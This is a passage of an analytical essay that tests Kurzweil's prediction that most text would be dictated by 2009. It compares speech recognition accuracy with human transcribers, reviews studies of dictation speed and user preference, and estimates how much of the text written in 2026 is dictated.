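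Software has improved since then. In June 2026, Wizwand's *Speech Recognition*, a page that collects benchmark results, listed an error rate of 1.3 percent on the newspaper test where Baidu's crowd workers had scored 5.0 percent. Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* described the audiobook tests as "effectively saturated" in April. Whisper was only slightly behind professionals in 2022, so the best current systems probably match or beat routine professional work on clear English recordings. The lead is smaller in conversation, where the best Switchboard result on Wizwand was 4.3 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for IBM's best transcriber.

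Difficult speech still causes many more errors. Codesota's *Speech Recognition* puts error rates for noisy, accented and multilingual speech at two to three times those for clean English, and Wizwand listed a rate of 51.6 percent on Sudanese speech that was unlike the software's training data. Systems can also make more errors in real use than on benchmarks. Kili Technology describes a 2020 study in which three commercial systems had error rates of 10.2 to 11.6 percent on the Switchboard benchmark but 16.5 to 19.2 percent on real customer service calls.

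Software can also invent text. According to Kili Technology, one study found made-up sentences in about 1 percent of Whisper's transcripts. During development, Radford and colleagues saw Whisper add plausible but usually wrong speaker names, because many of its training transcripts included names. They retrained it to stop this. The transcriptionists in the clinical study sometimes marked an unclear word with question marks, which counts as an error but shows the reader that the word is uncertain.

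### The earliest date for the accuracy claim

Apart from Pogue's test of his own voice, the earliest result showing software to be more accurate than people dates from December 2015, and it compared the software with crowd workers on English read aloud clearly. The earliest such result against professionals doing routine work dates from 2016 or 2017, for telephone calls between strangers. Even the earlier date is about six years after Kurzweil's 2009 deadline.

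Software has become "far more accurate" than people only at transcribing clear reading. By 2021 the best software made about a quarter as many errors on audiobooks as crowd workers had. None of these tests shows such a lead over professional transcriptionists, the group Kurzweil named. Today's software may have overtaken them on dictation too, but the 0.4 percent error rate in the corrected medical notes would be hard to beat by a wide margin.

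## How much text is dictated, and why typing persisted

Nobody appears to have measured what share of text people dictated in 2009 or any later year. The only evidence is company figures, small surveys and laboratory experiments, but it leaves little doubt that dictation produced only a tiny part of what people wrote in 2009. The share has grown since then, probably to a few percent.

### What counts as text

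Kurzweil left "text" undefined, and some of the possible definitions change the answer.

Dictation's share of text is larger when measured in words than in documents, because people say more than they type. In *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews*, Valli (2026) studied 252 interviews in which one group spoke their answers to an AI interviewer, another typed them and a third could do either. Spoken answers had 236 percent more words than typed ones. At that ratio, people who spoke 23 percent of their answers would produce half their words by speaking. The estimates below count words, because "the majority of text" suggests an amount of writing more than a number of documents. They include private messages, because Kurzweil insisted that "Text is text" and published writing is a small part of what people write.

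The share of text that counts as dictated depends most on whether automatic captions and meeting transcripts are included. An hour-long meeting at 150 words per minute produces 9,000 words, all transcribed by speech recognition, which fits the literal wording of Kurzweil's prediction. But he contrasted dictation with keyboards and separately predicted machines that would transcribe other people's speech for the deaf, so he evidently meant writing by voice. Software companies are now blurring the distinction between dictation and transcription. *Granola and Wispr are fighting for your Fn key* (Mehta, 2026) describes how Wispr, a dictation company, launched a meeting notetaker in August, and Granola, a notetaking company, added dictation in October.

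Text that a language model composes is neither typed nor dictated. Someone who speaks a ten-word request and gets a 500-word reply has dictated ten words. If a model only tidies up what a person said, though, it seems fair to count the result as dictation.

### Dictation in 2009

The best usage figure from around 2009 comes from a vendor. *Nuance Dragon dictation and search available for Apple iPhone from App Store* (Meisel, 2010) reports that Vlingo, whose phone app turned speech into messages, searches and calls, claimed over 100 million uses by some four million people, or about 25 uses each. *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues, 2016) cites a study in which young adults' text messages averaged about 11 words. If every use of Vlingo had been a message of that length, the average user would have dictated about 275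 words in total, less than many office workers type in a morning. The real figure was probably lower, since some uses were searches and calls.

Kurzweil estimated that millions of people used Nuance's dictation software on desktop computers. A few million people could not have produced most of the world's text, even if they had dictated everything they wrote.

### Two explanations from 2008

A year before the deadline, readers were already disagreeing about why people still typed, in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Disappointment in the Future* (2008), a post about Kurzweil's predictions now on the forum LessWrong. One thought the software was "not yet sophisticated enough to encourage wider use", and wouldn't be until it understood context almost as well as a person. Another replied that very accurate dictation software was already on sale, but that most people found it less useful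 than a keyboard for everyday tasks, and cited the "modest fate" of Dragon NaturallySpeaking. A third suggested that Kurzweil had overestimated the demand for speech recognition, since few had expected phone users to choose typing on number keys instead.

If people kept typing because dictation software made too many errors, they should have started dictating once errors became rare. Dictation should have stayed uncommon even then if they preferred keyboards.

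### What errors cost

Errors matter so much because correcting a word takes far longer than saying it. The time per finished word is roughly:

Seconds per word = 60 / speaking speed + error rate × seconds per correction

At 150 words per minute, speaking takes 0.4 seconds per word. Assume that finding and fixing an error takes 20 seconds. The net speeds are then:

| Words the software gets wrong | Net speed after corrections |
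|---|---|
| 10% | 25 words per minute |
| 5% | 43 words per minute |
| 2% | 75 words per minute |
| 1% | 100 words per minute |

With these numbers, someone who types 60 words per minute gains from dictation only if the error rate is below 3 percent.

In 1999, Karat and colleagues gave 24 people some training on commercial continuous speech recognition programs and had them copy and compose text by voice and by keyboard. Ruan and colleagues report that people copied text at 13.6 words per minute by voice and 32.5 by keyboard, and composed at only 7.8 by voice. Beginners often tried to fix errors by speaking again, but the software misheard the corrections too. Shneiderman notes in *The Limits of Speech Recognition* (2000) that some of these cascades of errors ran to 22 steps. More experienced users learned to make corrections with the keyboard.

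*User performance with speech recognition* (2001), a review that concentrates on disabled users, reported that dictation could potentially reach 150 words per minute, but people actually reached only 8 to 30. Larson and Mowatt wrote in *Speech error correction* (2003) that users spent much more time correcting errors than dictating new text.

Poor accuracy is therefore a good explanation for why people kept typing in the 1990s and early 2000s. It is a weaker explanation for desktop computers in 2009, when a careful speaker with a trained program and a good microphone could get error rates of about 1 to 3 percent. *A longitudinal evaluation of hands-free speech-based navigation during dictation* notes that computer users had not widely adopted speech recognition despite a reported accuracy of 98 percent.

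Dictation on phones was further behind. In January 2010, the investor Fred Wilson published *The Dictated Blog Post* exactly as his phone had transcribed it. "I'm doing it mainly as a test" came out as "I'm doing its name is a test", and "or on a" became "oregon". Even so, he was already dictating text messages to his children and thought that worked well.

### When speech became faster

By 2016, accuracy was no longer the main obstacle to dictating short messages in a quiet room. Ruan and colleagues, from Stanford, the University of Washington and Baidu, had 48 students copy short phrases on an iPhone, with half the students working in English and half in Mandarin. Each student entered 50 phrases with the phone's keyboard and 50 with Baidu's Deep Speech 2, making corrections by keyboard or voice.

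Speech reached 153 words per minute in English, compared with 52 for typing, and 123 in Mandarin, compared with 43. These speeds include corrections, which took only 8.5 percent of the time in the speech test. Slightly more errors remained in the dictated English text than in the typed text (0.55 percent of characters, compared with 0.35 percent). The conditions were close to ideal for dictation, though, because the phrases had no punctuation and the students didn't have to think of what to say. Two of the authors worked for Baidu when they planned and ran the study.

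Foley, Casiez and Vogel (2020), in *Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription*, added the thinking. They showed 28 people sets of three pictures, such as a boy, a boat and a cat, and asked for a sentence connecting them. On a later day the same people copied sentences. The average times per sentence were:

| Task | Preparation | Total time |
|---|---|---|
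| Composing by speech | 11.0 seconds | 20.8 seconds |
| Composing by keyboard | 5.3 seconds | 29.2 seconds |
| Copying by speech | 1.8 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| Copying by keyboard | 1.2 seconds | 16.9 seconds |

Speech was 45 percent faster than typing for copying text but only 29 percent faster for composing it. People who composed by speech took twice as long to begin as those who typed.

This comparison is with a phone keyboard. The composed sentences averaged 58 characters, or nearly 12 words at the standard five characters per word. Someone who prepared for 5.3 seconds and then typed at 45 words per minute would finish in about the same time as the people who dictated, and a faster typist would finish sooner. So dictation could be clearly faster than typing on a phone but save a good typist little or no time at a desk.

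### Why people kept typing

Of the 28 people in that experiment, 27 preferred speech for copying. For composing, 14 preferred typing and 12 preferred speech, even though speech was faster. Ten of the 28 had never used dictation before, nine had tried it once or twice, five used it monthly and only four used it weekly or daily. These results are more consistent with a preference for keyboards than with inaccurate speech recognition, although three participants occasionally had trouble with recognition.

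Shneiderman had offered a reason twenty years earlier. He argued that people can think more easily while typing than while speaking, because speaking uses the same short-term memory as solving problems, while moving the hands mostly does not. In a 1993 experiment, he and his students let 16 people give a word processor spoken commands such as "page down". This made most tasks 12 to 30 percent faster. But when people had to memorize mathematical symbols, turn the page and retype them, those using voice commands had more trouble remembering the symbols than those using a mouse. This evidence is narrow because the experiment tested spoken commands, not dictation. The longer preparation times that Foley and colleagues measured support his argument more directly, but in their study the speed of speech more than made up for the delay on a phone.

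Some older experiments removed most recognition errors by having a hidden typist play the part of the software. In one cited by Foley and colleagues, people composed two letters, and the researchers found no difference between this simulated dictation and typing. Business people had already dictated to secretaries, and a good secretary was at least as accurate as the software of 2009. One reader commented on Wilson's post that his father, a lawyer, used to dictate even the largest legal briefs but stopped when word processors spread. Secretaries had to be paid, so this doesn't prove that people disliked dictating, but accurate transcription was clearly not enough to keep them doing it.

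People still type partly because they can change a sentence halfway through, whereas the participants who dictated felt they had to plan it in advance. Another reader of Wilson's post thought that people are less coherent when they speak without preparation, and that better speech recognition would not change this. Others thought dictation was suitable for quick messages, but that typing was better for anything that needed careful wording.

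Other people nearby are another obstacle. Participants told Foley and colleagues that they worried about privacy and felt awkward talking to a phone in public, and a few were uncomfortable with only the experimenter in the room. Shneiderman also mentioned that an office full of people speaking would be disruptive. Noise affects the software too. Ruan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people entering data on the move had an error rate of 33 to 44 percent.

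Kurzweil had expected people to turn to speech on small devices because the devices lacked a convenient keyboard, but phone keyboards improved. The students in Ruan's experiment typed 52 words per minute on a touchscreen, and the phone corrected or completed words in half of the English trials. Meisel, who edited a speech industry newsletter and hoped phones would spread dictation, acknowledged in January 2010 that "most humans I know don't change their habits exponentially".

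Both explanations from 2008 were partly right. Errors held dictation back on desktop computers until the mid-2000s and on phones for several years longer. After that, most people still typed because they were used to it, could edit as they went and didn't want others to hear them.

### Medicine

Radiology is the best-known field in which dictation software became a normal way to write. Radiologists look at images while they report, so their eyes and often their hands are busy. They use a specialized vocabulary, repeat many phrases and often work in a quiet room. Shneiderman thought speech was helpful when people's hands and eyes were busy, and expected dictation to find niches in routine tasks.

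Medicine also lacked the main obstacle found elsewhere, because many doctors already dictated. Their employers could have software produce the first draft instead of a transcriptionist, while the doctors kept dictating. Transcriptionists were still correcting those drafts in 2016, which confirms that hospitals would use dictation software before it matched human accuracy. But medicine is weak evidence on whether people who type would start to dictate.

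### Dictation tools since 2025

Newer tools use language models to handle rambling speech. Wispr's app, Flow, works in any program that accepts text. It corrects grammar and misspoken language before inserting the words, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wispr raises $280M to power up natural speech-to-text using AI* (2026). Users can start a sentence badly, change direction and still get usable text, so they have less need to plan ahead.

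The growth figures come from the company and its investors. Wispr's *Our Series B, and what it means for you*, published in August 2026, claimed that people had written more than 60 billion words with Flow and that over 10,000 enterprises used it. The Next Web's *Wispr raised $280mn at $2bn to argue the text box is finished* pointed out that this conflicts with Fortune's figure of 100,000 businesses. *As its voice dictation app takes off, Wispr secures $25M* reported the company's earlier claims of a hundredfold increase in users within a year and 70 percent retention over 12 months. If both numbers are right, the retention rate describes a small group of early adopters, because only about one user in a hundred could have been using Flow for a year.

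Larger companies and competitors have also improved their dictation. *Granola's new voice typing feature lets you ditch the keyboard* (Agarwal, 2026) reported that Granola's version is free and works in any app. OpenAI upgraded dictation in ChatGPT in November, and Schwartz, who spent a day using it for *I talked to ChatGPT all day instead of typing* (2026), enjoyed it more than he expected. *Tanti preferiscono parlarci, con le AI* (Il Post, 2026) reported that more people are giving AI systems spoken instructions, especially at work. *The future of work sounds like whispering to your computer* (Ghoshal, 2026) looked at whispering as a way to dictate in open-plan offices.

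Independent evidence is more modest. In Valli's interviews, 55 percent of participants would rather have typed, for comfort and privacy, although they rated speaking and typing about equally easy. According to The Next Web, Matt Kraning, a partner at Wispr's lead investor, argued that free dictation has existed for a decade and almost nobody uses it. He has an interest in making older products look bad, but also in describing the market as large. Noise also remains a problem. Wispr admitted that Flow got more than 30 percent of words wrong in the hardest conditions, and promised an error rate of 5 to 10 percent with its next model.

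### A rough estimate for 2026

The Next Web dates Flow's arrival to about two years before August 2026. If people had dictated its 60 billion words evenly over that time, they would have averaged about 80 million a day. But Wispr claims its revenue grew by more than 150 percent in each of the last four quarters. If dictation grew at the same rate, people dictated about 60 percent of the words in the latest quarter, or roughly 400 million a day.

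The rest of the estimate depends on assumptions, chosen to be fairly generous to dictation:

| Input | Words per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dictated with Flow | 0.4 billion | Wispr's total and growth rate |
| Dictated with everything else | 20 billion | Assumption: 50 times as much as with Flow |
| Written by any method | 900 billion | Assumption: 3 billion people writing 300 words each |

Three hundred words is about 27 text messages of 11 words each. On these figures, people dictate 20.4 billion of 900 billion words, or 2.3 percent. Dictation would have to grow 22-fold to reach half if the total stayed the same. If each person writes only 100 words a day, the dictated share is 6.8 percent, and dictation would still have to grow more than sevenfold. A million doctors dictating 3,000 words a day would add only 3 billion words, about a third of one percent of the total.

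The survey in Foley's experiment provides a rough check. Four of the 28 participants dictated at least weekly. Assuming everyone wrote about the same amount, if those four dictated a quarter of their words and the others almost none, the group's dictated share was about 3.6 percent. Even if the four had dictated everything they wrote, the share would have been only 14 percent. The sample is small, and it dates from 2020 or earlier, so the share may well be higher now.

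For most text to be dictated, most people have to dictate regularly. If those who dictate speak 60 percent of their words, 83 percent of people have to dictate for half of all words to be spoken. Dictation needn't take up most of people's writing time, however. At the total composing times that Foley and colleagues measured on phones, people could dictate half of their words in 42 percent of their writing time.

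Counting transcripts and captions as dictated text could reverse the result for today. This estimate has each person writing about 300 words per day, which is two minutes of speech at 150 words per minute. The world's video captions and meeting notes may already exceed that average. YouTube was only just introducing automatic captions in 2009, so counting them could not have made the prediction correct.
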